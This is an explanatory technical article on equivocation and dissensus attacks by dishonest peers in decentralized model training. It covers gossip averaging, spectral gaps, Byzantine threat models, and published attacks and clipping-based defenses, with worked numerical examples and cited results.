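# Equivocation and dissensus attacks in peer-to-peer model training

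## How does model training work without a server, and what can a dishonest peer do?

In peer-to-peer model training, also called decentralized learning or decentralized federated learning, many computers train a machine learning model together without a central server. Each computer, or peer, keeps its own data and its own copy of the model. It trains its copy on that data and averages it with copies from a few other peers. The method suits groups of machines with no commonly trusted operator, or no link fast enough to carry all their traffic to one place, such as cars that learn from road images or sensors with short-range radios.

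In federated learning, the better-known arrangement, a server collects an update from every participant, combines the updates and sends one new model back to all. Removing the server eliminates a bottleneck and a single point of failure, but it also means that no single place receives every update. A dishonest peer can therefore send different models to different neighbors (equivocation), and it can choose those models so that the honest peers' copies never converge to a common model (dissensus).

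### One round of training

A model here is a long list of numbers, called its parameters, and x_i is the list that peer i holds. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors on example data. The gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a small random batch of the data.

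In decentralized stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, each peer starts a round with a gradient step on its own data. It sends the result to its neighbors, the peers it has a link to, and receives theirs. Then it takes a weighted average of the models it received and its own. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, write the whole round in one line:

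x_i ← Σ_j w_ij (x_j − η g_j)

Here g_j is the gradient that peer j computed, η is the step size, and w_ij is the mixing weight that peer i gives to peer j's model. The peers and their links form a graph, and w_ij is zero when peers i and j have no link.

The averaging part on its own is gossip averaging. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2019), in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication*, use an equivalent form that makes the mechanics easier to see:

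x_i ← x_i + Σ_j w_ij (x_j − x_i)

The mixing weight sets how strongly each neighbor's model pulls peer i's model toward it. The weights a peer gives its neighbors and itself add up to 1, and two honest neighbors give each other the same weight.

In a simple example, three peers are connected in a line, A–B–C, and each one's model is a single number. They start at 0, 3 and 9. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022), which introduced the dissensus attack, uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule to give each link a weight of 1/(d + 1), where d is the larger of the two peers' neighbor counts. Both links here get a weight of 1/3. In the first round, A moves a third of the way toward B, from 0 to 1, and C moves a third of the way toward B, from 9 to 7. B moves down 1 toward A and up 2 toward C, so it goes from 3 to 4.

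| Round | A | B | C | Mean | Consensus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 | 4 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 3.92 | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0.004 |

The mean stays the same because A and B give each other's models equal weight, so A gains exactly what B loses to it. The last column shows the consensus distance, which is the average squared distance of the peers' models from their mean. It starts at (16 + 1 + 25)/3 = 14.

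Each round of real training begins with gradient steps that can push the models apart again, so the consensus distance does not simply shrink to zero. The size of this effect depends on heterogeneity, the differences between the peers' data and so between their gradients. The usual measure, ζ², is an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest peers' gradients and their mean. Suppose one peer's data favor the value 0 and another's favor 10, with errors of x²/2 and (x − 10)²/2. At x = 5 their gradients are 5 and −5, the mean gradient is 0, and ζ² is 25. With a step size of 0.1 the peers move to 4.5 and 5.5, and an even average returns them both to 5. If they stop averaging, they drift to 0 and 10. In their experiments on handwritten digits, He and colleagues include an extreme case in which one cluster of peers holds only the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9.

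Even when every peer is honest, differences between their models can reduce accuracy. Kong and colleagues trained an image classifier on a ring, where each peer has two neighbors. With 16 peers it reached 92.40% accuracy, against 92.91% with exact averaging over all peers; with 64 peers the figures were 89.58% and 92.71%. They also prove that decentralized training converges as fast as centralized training when the distance between models stays below a threshold, the critical consensus distance. The lost accuracy may be partly recoverable. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (2025) reports that averaging all the models once can bring sparsely connected training close to federated learning, even with heterogeneous data. However, this finding depends on limited but non-zero communication during training, which a dissensus attack tries to cancel.

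### How quickly peers agree

In the three-peer example, each round after the first leaves every peer two thirds as far from the mean as before. The spectral gap, γ, captures this speed. In the definition of He and colleagues, one round of gossip shrinks the peers' overall distance from their mean to at most 1 − γ times what it was. The line A–B–C has a gap of 1/3. Add a link between A and C, keep all weights at 1/3, and everyone reaches the mean in a single round, so the gap is 1. A graph in two separate pieces has a gap of 0. (The consensus distance is a squared quantity, so it falls by the square of the factor, here 4/9.)

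Peers in larger sparse graphs take much longer to agree. Koloskova and colleagues list the standard results that the inverse of the gap grows with the square of the number of peers on a ring, but only in proportion to that number on a torus, a grid whose opposite edges join up. Doubling the number of peers in a large ring therefore roughly quadruples the number of rounds they need to agree.

Algebraic connectivity, μ2, is another measure of the same property of a graph. It is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with −w_ij in the entry for each pair of neighbors and each peer's total link weight on the diagonal. Suppose each peer holds a value, and the values average zero but are not all zero. For a connected graph, μ2 is the smallest possible ratio of the weighted squared differences, summed across all links, to the sum of the squared values. It is small when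 peers can disagree widely overall while almost every pair of neighbors agrees. With every link weighted 1, the line A–B–C has μ2 = 1, and adding a link between A and C raises it to 3. If the line instead loses the link between B and C, C is disconnected and this minimum drops to 0.

Papers differ on how to compute a spectral gap from μ2. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) divides μ2 by the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. For the line of three peers, this again gives 1/3, but the two definitions generally give somewhat different values.

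The graph that matters most for these attacks is the "dumbbell", which has two fully connected clusters and a single link between them. Suppose each cluster has ten peers, and one cluster starts with the value 0 and the other with the value 1. In the first round, eighteen of the twenty peers receive only values equal to their own, so they don't change. The two peers joined by the link between clusters each move by 1/11, and in the next round averaging with their own clusters moves them most of the way back. The clusters influence each other only through this weak effect. He and colleagues report a gap of 0.0154 for this graph, so a disagreement between the clusters takes about 45 rounds to halve. A second link between the clusters raises the gap to 0.0286 and cuts the time to about 24 rounds. In a torus of nine peers, the gap is 0.131 and halving a disagreement takes about five rounds.

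### The Byzantine threat model

A Byzantine peer is one that may behave in any way. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. In the strong version that He et al. assume, Byzantine peers can send whatever they like, collude with one another, and know the data, models and algorithm of every honest peer. They cannot alter an honest peer's memory or tamper with a message between two honest peers. The honest peers must also form a connected graph among themselves, since otherwise some of them could reach each other only through an attacker. Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, assume a slightly weaker attacker, who sees every message and every mixing weight but not the training data.

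Plain gossip averaging has no protection against a dishonest peer. In *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that a single attacker can shift the model of a peer several links away by any amount it chooses. Each honest peer along the path dilutes the shift by a factor of one plus its neighbor count, so the attacker inflates its message to compensate. To move a peer three links away, where each peer on the path has four neighbors, the attacker sends 125 times the shift it wants, and the shift arrives three rounds later. A message that large is easy to spot, and local filters such as the trimmed mean, which drops extreme values, are designed to remove it, but equivocation and dissensus attacks don't need large messages.

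Equivocation is an old concept in distributed computing. *Bridging Theory and Practice* (2026), a taxonomy of security properties, describes it as sending different messages to different recipients in the same run of a protocol that requires the same message for all. Gossip averaging has this requirement, since a peer is supposed to send its one current model to all its neighbors. *On Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types and Equivocation in Byzantine Setups* (2021) notes that each conflicting message looks valid on its own, so only someone who holds two of them or sees the whole system can detect the fraud. Equivocation also makes faulty computers harder to tolerate. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) recalls that computers that must agree on a value can ordinarily tolerate f faulty ones only if there are more than 3f in total, while more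 than 2f are enough if a broadcast channel forces every sender to tell everyone the same thing. Tolerating one faulty computer therefore takes at least four computers without such a channel and three with it.

A dissensus attack sends each honest peer a message chosen to cancel or reverse its movement toward its honest neighbors. He and colleagues explain that the attack makes the consensus distance fall more slowly than it should, or grow.

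Equivocation is a capability, and dissensus is a goal that an attacker can use it to achieve. Suppose honest peers A and B hold 0 and 10, a Byzantine peer Z has a link to both, and all weights are 1/3. If Z must send both peers the same number m, they both compute (10 + m)/3, so Z can choose the value they agree on but cannot prevent them from agreeing. If Z can instead send −10 to A and 20 to B, A computes (0 + 10 − 10)/3 = 0 and B computes (0 + 10 + 20)/3 = 10, so both keep their original values.

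Equivocation and dissensus don't always go together. A Byzantine peer with only one honest neighbor can keep that neighbor from reaching consensus with the other honest peers without sending conflicting messages. Equivocation also has other uses, such as cutting a single victim off from the group, as Raynal and colleagues do.

A server prevents both equivocation and dissensus attacks. Each participant in federated learning sends one message to one recipient, so it cannot tell different recipients different things. The server then returns a single model to everyone, so all honest participants begin the next round with a consensus distance of zero, whatever the attacker sent. Li, Bhujel and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions*, call this property global model consistency and point out that peer-to-peer averaging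 lacks it. With a server, a malicious participant can still spoil the shared model, but everyone receives the same spoiled model. These protections depend on an honest server, since a dishonest one could equivocate to every participant at once.

### Counting a Byzantine peer's influence

On a general graph, He et al. measure an attacker's strength by the Byzantine weight b_i, the total mixing weight that honest peer i gives to its Byzantine neighbors. They consider the share of participants the attacker controls, which is the obvious measure when there is a server, irrelevant on such a graph. A Byzantine peer can send a different message along each link, so it can influence each neighbor separately, and its influence on peer i depends on how much weight peer i gives it.

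If two of a network's 1,000 peers (0.2%) are Byzantine, and both are neighbors of an honest peer that gives each of its three neighbors a weight of 1/4, that peer's Byzantine weight is 1/2. In another network, a hundred Byzantine peers may connect to the honest ones through a single link of weight 0.05, which gives one honest peer a Byzantine weight of 0.05 and the others zero. Li and colleagues conclude that a rule that is safe while fewer than a third of all participants are malicious can fail for a victim whose neighbors are mostly malicious. Byzantine weight matches the Byzantine share of the whole network only when every peer is linked to every other and all weights are equal.

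The attackers' positions also matter because the relevant gap and algebraic connectivity are those of the honest peers' graph, which is what remains after removing the Byzantine peers and their links. Gaucher and colleagues note that the same network can therefore meet the conditions for a robustness guarantee when the Byzantine peers are well spread, but fail to meet them when an adversary chooses their positions.

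An attacker might also lie to increase its weight. Under the Metropolis–Hastings rule, neighbors tell each other how many links they have, and a peer that reports fewer links can get a larger weight. He et al. show that this gain is limited, because an honest peer with d neighbors never gives any one of them a weight above 1/(d + 1). The limit is 5% for a peer with nineteen neighbors. A peer on a ring has only two neighbors, so the limit is a third, and one Byzantine neighbor can have as much weight as the peer itself.

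## What does a peer gain by sending different models to different neighbors?

A Byzantine peer can ruin a model without equivocating, for example by sending every neighbor the same bad parameters. The extra damage it can do by sending each neighbor a different model depends on the graph and on the rule honest peers use to combine models. The difference is clearest on a complete graph, where every peer is linked to every other.

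### Identical inputs give identical outputs

Suppose each of n peers sends one model to all the others, and each honest peer then applies the same deterministic rule to the full set of n models, its own included. The rule could be a plain mean, a median or something more elaborate. All honest peers put the same models into the same rule, so they all finish the round with the same model and a consensus distance of zero. The Byzantine peers may have made that model useless, but they cannot make the honest peers disagree. On a complete graph, disagreement therefore requires inconsistent messages. (Staying silent toward some peers and not others counts as inconsistent.)

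By sending different values to different neighbors, a Byzantine peer can keep honest peers from agreeing even when they aggregate with the median. For example, suppose four honest peers hold 0, 2, 8 and 10, and a fifth peer is Byzantine. If it sends 5 to everyone, every honest peer computes 5. If it instead sends 2 to the two lower peers and 8 to the two higher ones, they compute 2, 2, 8 and 8. They stay at those values for as long as it repeats the same messages, and every value it sends lies within the range of honest values.

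Equivocation doesn't guarantee lasting disagreement, though. Suppose the peers at 2, 2, 8 and 8 switch to a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest of the five values. Even if the attacker sends the most divisive values it can, one pair moves to 4 and the other to 6. The gap shrinks from 6 to 2, and it keeps shrinking by two thirds each round. In training, gradient steps would reopen some of the gap.

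The argument holds only if the aggregation rule treats a peer's own model like any other and the graph is complete. A rule that compares each received model with the peer's own, such as clipping, can give two peers different results from the same set of models. On a sparse graph, honest peers receive different sets of models, and an attacker can exploit those differences even while sending every neighbor the same model.

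### Malicious and Byzantine nodes

Control engineers who study how sensors or robots can agree on a number have a separate name for an attacker that cannot equivocate. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) call a node "malicious" if it ignores the update rule but sends all its neighbors the same value. A "Byzantine" node can also send different values to different neighbors, so every malicious node is Byzantine, but some Byzantine nodes are not malicious. The malicious case fits networks where nodes broadcast by radio or observe each other directly. The Byzantine case becomes possible when pairs of nodes have separate links.

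*Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), for example, still uses this vocabulary. Computer scientists usually describe the same restriction as a property of the network, called local broadcast, and *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

LeBlanc and colleagues work out which graphs let honest nodes agree under each kind of attack. In their local filter, each node discards up to F received values above its own and up to F below it, where F is the number of attackers it must tolerate, then averages the rest with its own value. Connectivity is the wrong measure for this filter, so they define a new one, r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbors outside its own group.

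Against F Byzantine nodes, the filter works if and only if the graph containing only the honest nodes is (F + 1)-robust. The proof that this condition is necessary uses an equivocation attack. If the condition fails, there are two groups in which no honest node has more than F honest neighbors outside its own group. In the attack, one group starts with the highest value in the network and the other with the lowest. The Byzantine nodes send the high value to the high group and the low value to the low group. Each honest node in these groups then discards all the values from honest nodes outside its group as extreme, so neither group's value ever changes.

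A malicious node cannot agree with both groups at once, so the condition is different. For any two groups of nodes in the whole graph, attackers included, either every node in one of the groups must have at least F + 1 neighbors outside its own group, or at least F + 1 nodes across the two groups must. On a complete graph, this condition requires at least 2F + 1 nodes, while the Byzantine condition requires at least 3F + 1.

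*Resilient Quantized Consensus in Multi-Hop Relay Networks* (2025) finds a similar difference on a cycle whose nodes relay their neighbors' values. The cycle needs extra links or external authentication only when the attackers are Byzantine.

Malicious nodes can still block agreement on sparse graphs. In one example from LeBlanc and colleagues, two nodes that never change their starting values keep two groups of honest nodes from agreeing with each other, despite the filter. Under plain averaging, a single node that never changes its value can bring the whole network to that value.

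### What identical messages are worth

The nodes in these examples approach agreement gradually. Exact agreement is stricter. Each node starts with 0 or 1, and all honest nodes must settle in finite time on the same output, which must be some honest node's input. Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, compare the requirements for tolerating f faulty nodes with and without equivocation.

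Point-to-point links require at least 3f + 1 nodes and a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, where connectivity is the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits the graph. Khan and colleagues prove that under local broadcast, every node needs at least 2f neighbors and the connectivity must be at least ⌊3f/2⌋ + 1. Each pair of conditions is necessary and sufficient.

| Faulty nodes | Fewest nodes, point-to-point | Connectivity, point-to-point | Fewest nodes, local broadcast | Connectivity, local broadcast |
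|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 31 | 21 | 21 | 16 |

A ring of five nodes can tolerate one faulty node under local broadcast, but not with point-to-point links. Suppose node 1 sends a message to node 4 by both routes, one through nodes 2 and 3 and the other through node 5. If node 3 alters the message, node 4 receives two versions and cannot tell which is right. But under local broadcast, node 2 also receives the altered version, because it is a neighbor of node 3, and reports this to node 1. Node 1 cannot tell whether node 3 altered the message or node 2 made a false report, but one of them must be faulty. Since there is only one faulty node, node 1 can trust node 5 and everything that arrives through it.

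Khan and colleagues also consider networks where only t of the f faulty nodes can equivocate. On a complete graph, their conditions require at least 2f + 1 + t nodes, so each faulty node that can equivocate raises the minimum by one.

Meeting these thresholds guarantees only that some protocol works, possibly a very slow one. The general algorithm of Khan and colleagues runs one phase for every possible set of up to f faulty nodes, which for 20 nodes and f = 6 means 60,460 phases. If the connectivity is at least 2f, a faster algorithm takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of nodes. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Arbitrary Directed Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) extends the result to one-way links, but its algorithm also needs exponentially many rounds. Peers in training usually exchange models once per round and average them immediately, so they don't get this protection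 even when the network meets the thresholds.

### Overriding a neighbor's model

Raynal and colleagues designed two attacks on training in which a single Byzantine peer sends each neighbor a tailored message. Their state-override attack replaces a neighbor's model with one the attacker chooses.

Under plain averaging, the attacker first calculates what the honest models, including peer i's own, contribute to peer i's average. It then subtracts this honest part from the target model and divides the result by its own weight:

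m_i = (x_target − Σ_j w_ij x_j) / w_ib

The sum runs over honest peers only, including i, and w_ib is the weight that peer i gives the attacker. When peer i averages, the honest sum cancels, leaving the target. Suppose peer i holds 2, its two honest neighbors hold 4 and 6, all weights are 1/4 and the target is 0. The honest sum is 3, so the attacker sends −12, and peer i computes (2 + 4 + 6 − 12)/4 = 0.

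The attacker needs to know every model that peer i receives and the weights peer i uses. Raynal and colleagues point out that the attacker can get the models by linking to all of peer i's neighbors.

On a sparse graph, the attacker usually needs to send each neighbor a different message. If another neighbor averages honest models of 6, 8 and 10 with the same weights, −12 would leave its average at 3, and it takes −24 to bring it to 0. On a complete graph with equal weights, the honest part of the average is the same for everyone, so a single message overrides all the honest peers. A single message also works against a server that takes a plain average. Even on a sparse graph, an attacker can send the target itself to every neighbor each round and gradually pull their models toward it. Equivocation makes the override faster and more exact, but the basic attack doesn't require it.

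### Excluding one peer

Their other attack, called sandtrap, cuts one victim off from the group. The attacker uses the same formula but sets the target to the victim's own current model, so averaging its neighbors' models leaves the victim's model unchanged. In the example above, the attacker would send −4, since (2 + 4 + 6 − 4)/4 = 2. The victim continues to train on its own data but learns nothing from anyone else. The attacker sends the other peers a harmless-looking combination of honest models that leaves out the victim's.

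This attack depends on equivocation whenever the attacker has other neighbors it wants to leave undisturbed. If it had to send −4 to everyone, it would shift the rest of the group's models too. On a complete graph where peers follow the same symmetric rule, an attacker that sent identical messages could not exclude the victim, because the victim would compute the same model as everyone else.

The attacker can only partly hide the victim from the others. The victim's honest neighbors still receive its model directly and average it in.

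### Tests against clipping

Raynal and colleagues tested both attacks on ClippedGossip (also called self-centered clipping), a defense by He and colleagues. Each peer limits the difference between a received model and its own to a maximum length, the clipping radius, so no neighbor can move its model far in one round. Eight honest peers and one Byzantine peer trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits for 300 epochs, with the digits divided among the peers by class. The attacker had four neighbors on the torus and two on the dumbbell. The table shows average classification accuracies. Its "ideal" radius requires knowing which neighbors are honest, so real peers could not compute it.

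| Graph | Clipping radius | No attack | State override | Exclusion: victim | Exclusion: other honest peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus | Ideal | 83.9% | 9.8% | 15.4% | 62.1% |
| Torus | Fixed at 1 | 87.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell | Ideal | 62.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.3% |
| Dumbbell | Fixed at 1 | 80.8% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

For the state override, the target was a model with all parameters set to zero, which guesses at random. Clipping slowed the attack, but every honest peer still reached the target within 150 epochs. The ideal clipping radius helped the attacker because it grows when honest models are far apart. The attack pushed them apart, which made the radius up to 1,000 times larger early in training than in a run without an attack.

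The exclusion attack trapped the victim, but it also hurt the other honest peers, which lost between 19 and 46 percentage points. Some of that loss was unavoidable, because the victim was the main source of certain digits and, in the dumbbell network, also the bridge between the two clusters. The three other peers on the victim's side of the dumbbell did worse than the four on the opposite side.

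These results show that clipping can fail badly against one well-placed attacker with a large weight. They are weaker evidence about equivocation, because Raynal and colleagues did not test an attacker that had to send everyone the same message. Clipping greatly shrinks a large message but keeps its direction, so an attacker that sent the all-zero model to every neighbor in every round would also pull them toward zero. The state override might therefore have succeeded without equivocation, perhaps more slowly.

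### Gaining a competitive advantage

Some attackers want a good model for themselves and a worse one for everyone else. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of banks that jointly train fraud detectors, a few of which collude to get the best one. These selfish peers send their real models to one another and a specially crafted model to each victim.

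Crude sabotage would backfire, because the selfish peers also learn from the victims' models. The attack therefore balances two aims. Let x be the victim's model before averaging, h the result it would get from honest models alone, and y the result it actually gets. The selfish peers choose their messages to make this as small as possible:

‖y − x‖² − λ‖y − h‖²

The first term keeps the victim close to its own model, which contains useful information about its data. The second moves it away from what it would have learned from the other honest peers, and λ sets the balance between the two. For λ below 1, the best result for the attackers is y = (x − λh)/(1 − λ), if they can reach it. If x is 4 and h is 6, then λ = 0 gives 4, so the victim's model does not change, as in the exclusion attack. With λ = 0.5, the result is 2, so the victim moves as far away from the honest average as it should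 have moved toward it.

Medians and trimmed means limit how far the attackers can push y, but within those limits the attackers can set y to any value. Jia and colleagues derive the messages that do this and prove them optimal for plain averaging, the median and the trimmed mean.

They tested the attack mainly on complete graphs with 20 peers, six of them selfish. The average accuracies on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, were as follows.

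| Averaging rule | No attack | Selfish peers under attack | Victims under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.7% | 47.5% | 32.6% |
| Median | 64.4% | 54.3% | 42.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 64.4% | 59.7% | 48.4% |

If the two groups had trained separately, the selfish peers would have reached 50.5% and the victims 57.8%. With the median and trimmed mean, the selfish peers did better than they would have as a separate group, and the victims would have done better if they had expelled them. With plain averaging, the attack used λ = 0, and the victims ended close to the 30.7% they would have reached by each training alone. The attack also left the selfish peers worse off than if they had trained as a separate group. On the two other datasets, one of handwritten characters and one of tweets, the gap between selfish peers and victims ranged from 4.5 to 15.2 points.

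Twenty peers with six attackers just satisfy the 3f + 1 requirement for exact agreement, so the honest peers could in principle have run a protocol to agree on what each selfish peer had sent. They lost because they exchanged models once and averaged them immediately.

As designed, the attack needs a different message for each victim, since each has its own x. If everyone had to receive the same messages on a complete graph, victims using a median or a trimmed mean would all end the round with the same model, and the attackers could no longer keep each victim at a different one. They could still degrade that shared model while keeping a better one for themselves. Jia and colleagues expect that enforcing identical messages would weaken the attack but might not stop it, though they didn't test this.

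### Isolation without equivocation

In *User Isolation Poisoning on Decentralized Federated Learning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) claim to isolate peers with an attack that sends no conflicting messages. Each attacker collects its neighbors' models and trains a graph neural network on the correlations among them. The network then distorts those correlations to produce a malicious model that still resembles the honest ones in direction and distance. Each attacker makes one such model per round, and nothing in the method adapts it to the recipient, so forcing peers to send everyone the same message would not prevent this attack.

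The abstract reports that the attack reduces test accuracy by 49.5%. In the results, that number is the difference between accuracy under this attack and accuracy under an older, weaker one, not accuracy without an attack. It was measured on a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The closest thing to a comparison with attack-free training is the change in the loss, the error that training is meant to minimize. With 40 honest peers and five attackers on a ring, the average loss rose from 0.2 to 0.3 on handwritten digits, from 3 to 5 on CIFAR-10 and from 8 to 11 on the house numbers. With ten attackers, it reached 13 on CIFAR-10 and 31 on the house numbers.

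The attack clearly does harm, but there is little evidence that it works by isolating honest peers. Its formal objective is to raise the training loss, and the experiments report loss, accuracy and similarity between models, none of which measures how much influence a particular honest peer lost.

### Is training without a server always less robust?

Raynal and colleagues conclude from their attacks that decentralized learning is always less robust than federated learning, whatever the graph or averaging rule. The comparison assumes an honest server. They argue that a peer-to-peer attacker can see individual models, while a participant in federated learning sees only the combined one. They also argue that the attacker can single out one victim, has more influence on its neighbors, and can send different models to different neighbors.

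An attacker can have more influence over its neighbors in peer-to-peer training than over participants who share a server. With nine participants and equal weights, it has 1/9 of the weight in a server's average but 1/3 in each neighbor's average on a ring. Raynal and colleagues ran the dissensus attack on a ring, a denser graph and a complete graph, and the honest participants' models ended up closest together on the complete graph.

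But the attacker on the ring has only two neighbors, and the weights they give it add up to 2/3, while on a complete graph the weights from eight peers add up to 8/9. When peers give each other equal weights, this total cannot exceed 1, so a sparse graph concentrates an attacker's direct influence on a few peers without increasing it overall. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, point out that if a server fails to filter out a poisoned update, it reaches every participant in one round, whereas on a sparse graph it has to spread from neighbor to neighbor. In their ring example, a backdoor (hidden behavior that a special input triggers) survived for only a few links from its source. Without a server, the least protected peer is therefore worse off, but a peer far from the attacker may be better off, at least for a while.

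To isolate the effect of equivocation, Raynal and colleagues compared training through a server with training on a complete graph, where the attacker has the same weight in both. The peer-to-peer attacker sent each peer its own model back with a little noise, while the attacker facing the server could only send a noisy copy of the honest average. With plain averaging, the peer-to-peer models became less accurate than the server's. Sending back a peer's own model gives that model extra weight in the peer's average, so the differences between honest models shrink to roughly a tenth of their size each round instead of vanishing.

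With two robust averaging rules, however, the gap nearly disappeared. The attack had little effect on the complete graph, and Raynal and colleagues describe the accuracy there and with a server as extremely close. This was a weak attack, so a stronger one might still separate the two. Logic alone supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that a peer-to-peer attacker on a complete graph can do at least as much damage as it could through an honest server using the same symmetric rule, because it can always send everyone the same message. Whether it can do more depends on the rule. Matching the server also takes more communication. With nine participants, a complete graph needs 72 messages per round, compared with 18 for a server.

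## How does a dissensus attack keep honest models apart?

The exclusion attack cancels what a single victim would have learned from its honest neighbors. A dissensus attack does this to every honest peer the attackers can reach, or even pushes these peers' models away from those of their honest neighbors.

### The zero-sum attack

An older attack also worked by canceling the honest neighbors' models. Peng, Li and Ling (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks*, tested a "zero-sum" attack, in which the messages a peer receives in each round add up to zero. Each Byzantine neighbor of peer i sends

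m_i = −(Σ_k x_k) / f_i

The sum runs over the honest neighbors of peer i, and f_i is the number of its Byzantine neighbors. If all weights are equal, everything the peer receives cancels out, and a peer with d neighbors ends the round with its own model divided by d + 1.

The zero-sum attack does not have the same effect as cutting off communication, although He and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Suppose honest peers A and B hold the values 100 and 110, a Byzantine peer Z has a link to both, and all weights are 1/3. Z sends −110 to A and −100 to B. A computes (100 + 110 − 110)/3 = 33.3, and B computes (110 + 100 − 100)/3 = 36.7. Both values have fallen by two thirds, and the gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 3.3. If Z keeps repeating the attack, both models converge to zero. The zero-sum attack is therefore closer to the state-override attack with an all-zero target than to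 a dissensus attack.

It is also easy to spot, because the message to A is 210 away from A's own model, while the honest message from B is only 10 away. Peng and colleagues ran the attack on a random graph of 30 peers, three of them Byzantine, in which each pair had a 70% chance of a link. A typical honest peer had about 18 honest neighbors and two Byzantine ones, so each Byzantine message was roughly nine times as large as the average honest model and had the opposite sign.

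The peers trained a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits divided among them at random. Plain gossip averaging failed. Two methods based on the trimmed mean worked, and so did Peng and colleagues' proposed method, which lets each neighbor shift each parameter by only a small fixed amount per round. All three did only slightly worse when the share of Byzantine peers rose toward half.

### Reversing the pull of honest neighbors

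The dissensus attack starts from the recipient's own model instead of from zero. In gossip averaging, the honest neighbors of peer i together move its model by

p_i = Σ_k w_ik (x_k − x_i)

where k runs over the honest neighbors. Call this the honest pull. In the attack that He and colleagues define, each Byzantine neighbor of peer i sends

m_i = x_i − ε p_i / b_i

Here b_i is the Byzantine weight of peer i, and ε is a positive number that sets the strength of the attack. Every Byzantine message differs from x_i by −ε p_i / b_i. The Byzantine neighbors have a total weight of b_i, so together they move the peer by b_i times this difference, which is −ε p_i. Adding the honest pull gives the peer's next model:

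x_i ← x_i + (1 − ε) p_i

With ε = 1 the two movements cancel and the peer stays where it is. This is the same message that the exclusion attack sends to its victim. With ε between 0 and 1 the peer moves toward its honest neighbors more slowly than it should, and with ε above 1 it moves away from them. Dividing by b_i makes the outcome independent of the attackers' weight, at least under plain averaging, because attackers with less weight send a more distant message. (The appendix of the paper prints the formula with the honest neighbors' weight in the denominator. This is a misprint, since the proof beside it works only with the Byzantine weight.)

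The dissensus attack is partly based on inner product manipulation, an attack on federated learning. Dishonest participants in that attack reverse the sign of the average honest gradient, multiply it by a factor small enough for the result to pass as honest, and send it to the server. Without a server, attackers have different neighbors and exchange models instead of gradients, so He and colleagues replaced the average honest gradient with the pull that honest neighbors exert on each recipient.

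In the earlier example, honest peer A is at 0, honest peer B is at 10, and all weights are 1/3. The honest pull on A is 10/3 and the Byzantine weight is 1/3, so the Byzantine peer Z sends −10ε to A. By the same calculation, it sends 10 + 10ε to B.

| ε | Message to A | Message to B | A after one round | B after one round | Gap after one round | Gap after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
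| 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 15 | 1.67 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 0.17 |
| 1 | −10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | −15 | 25 | −1.67 | 11.67 | 13.33 | 178 |
| 2 | −20 | 30 | −3.33 | 13.33 | 16.67 | 1,654 |

Every row of the table depends on equivocation, since A and B would agree at once if Z had to send them both the same number.

How suspicious a message looks depends on the attackers' weight. If a peer has nine honest neighbors and one Byzantine neighbor, all with equal weight, a message with ε = 1 is nine times as far from the peer's model as the average of its honest neighbors. To be no farther away than that average, the attacker has to reduce ε to 1/9, which cancels only 11% of the honest neighbors' pull.

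Disagreement among the honest neighbors makes the attack easier to hide. If a peer at 0 has honest neighbors at −8 and 10, their pulls nearly cancel, and one Byzantine neighbor of equal weight can hold the peer in place by sending −2. That message is closer to the peer's own model than either honest one. He et al. note that a larger ε does more damage but is easier to detect, and they use values from 0.05 to 1.5 in their experiments. Whatever the value of ε, the attacker needs the same knowledge as for a state override.

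### The attack during training

In training, an attack with ε = 1 cancels the averaging step, but the peers still take gradient steps, so each one trains as if it were alone.

Suppose a Byzantine peer Z is linked to both peers from the earlier example, whose data favor the values 0 and 10, and the step size is again 0.1. If the gap between the two peers' models is g, the gradient steps change it to 0.9g + 1, and averaging then multiplies the result by (1 + 2ε)/3. When ε is 0, Z sends each peer's model back to it, and the gap settles at 0.48. The gap settles at 1.67 when ε = 0.5 and at 10 when ε = 1, where each peer's model suits only its own data.

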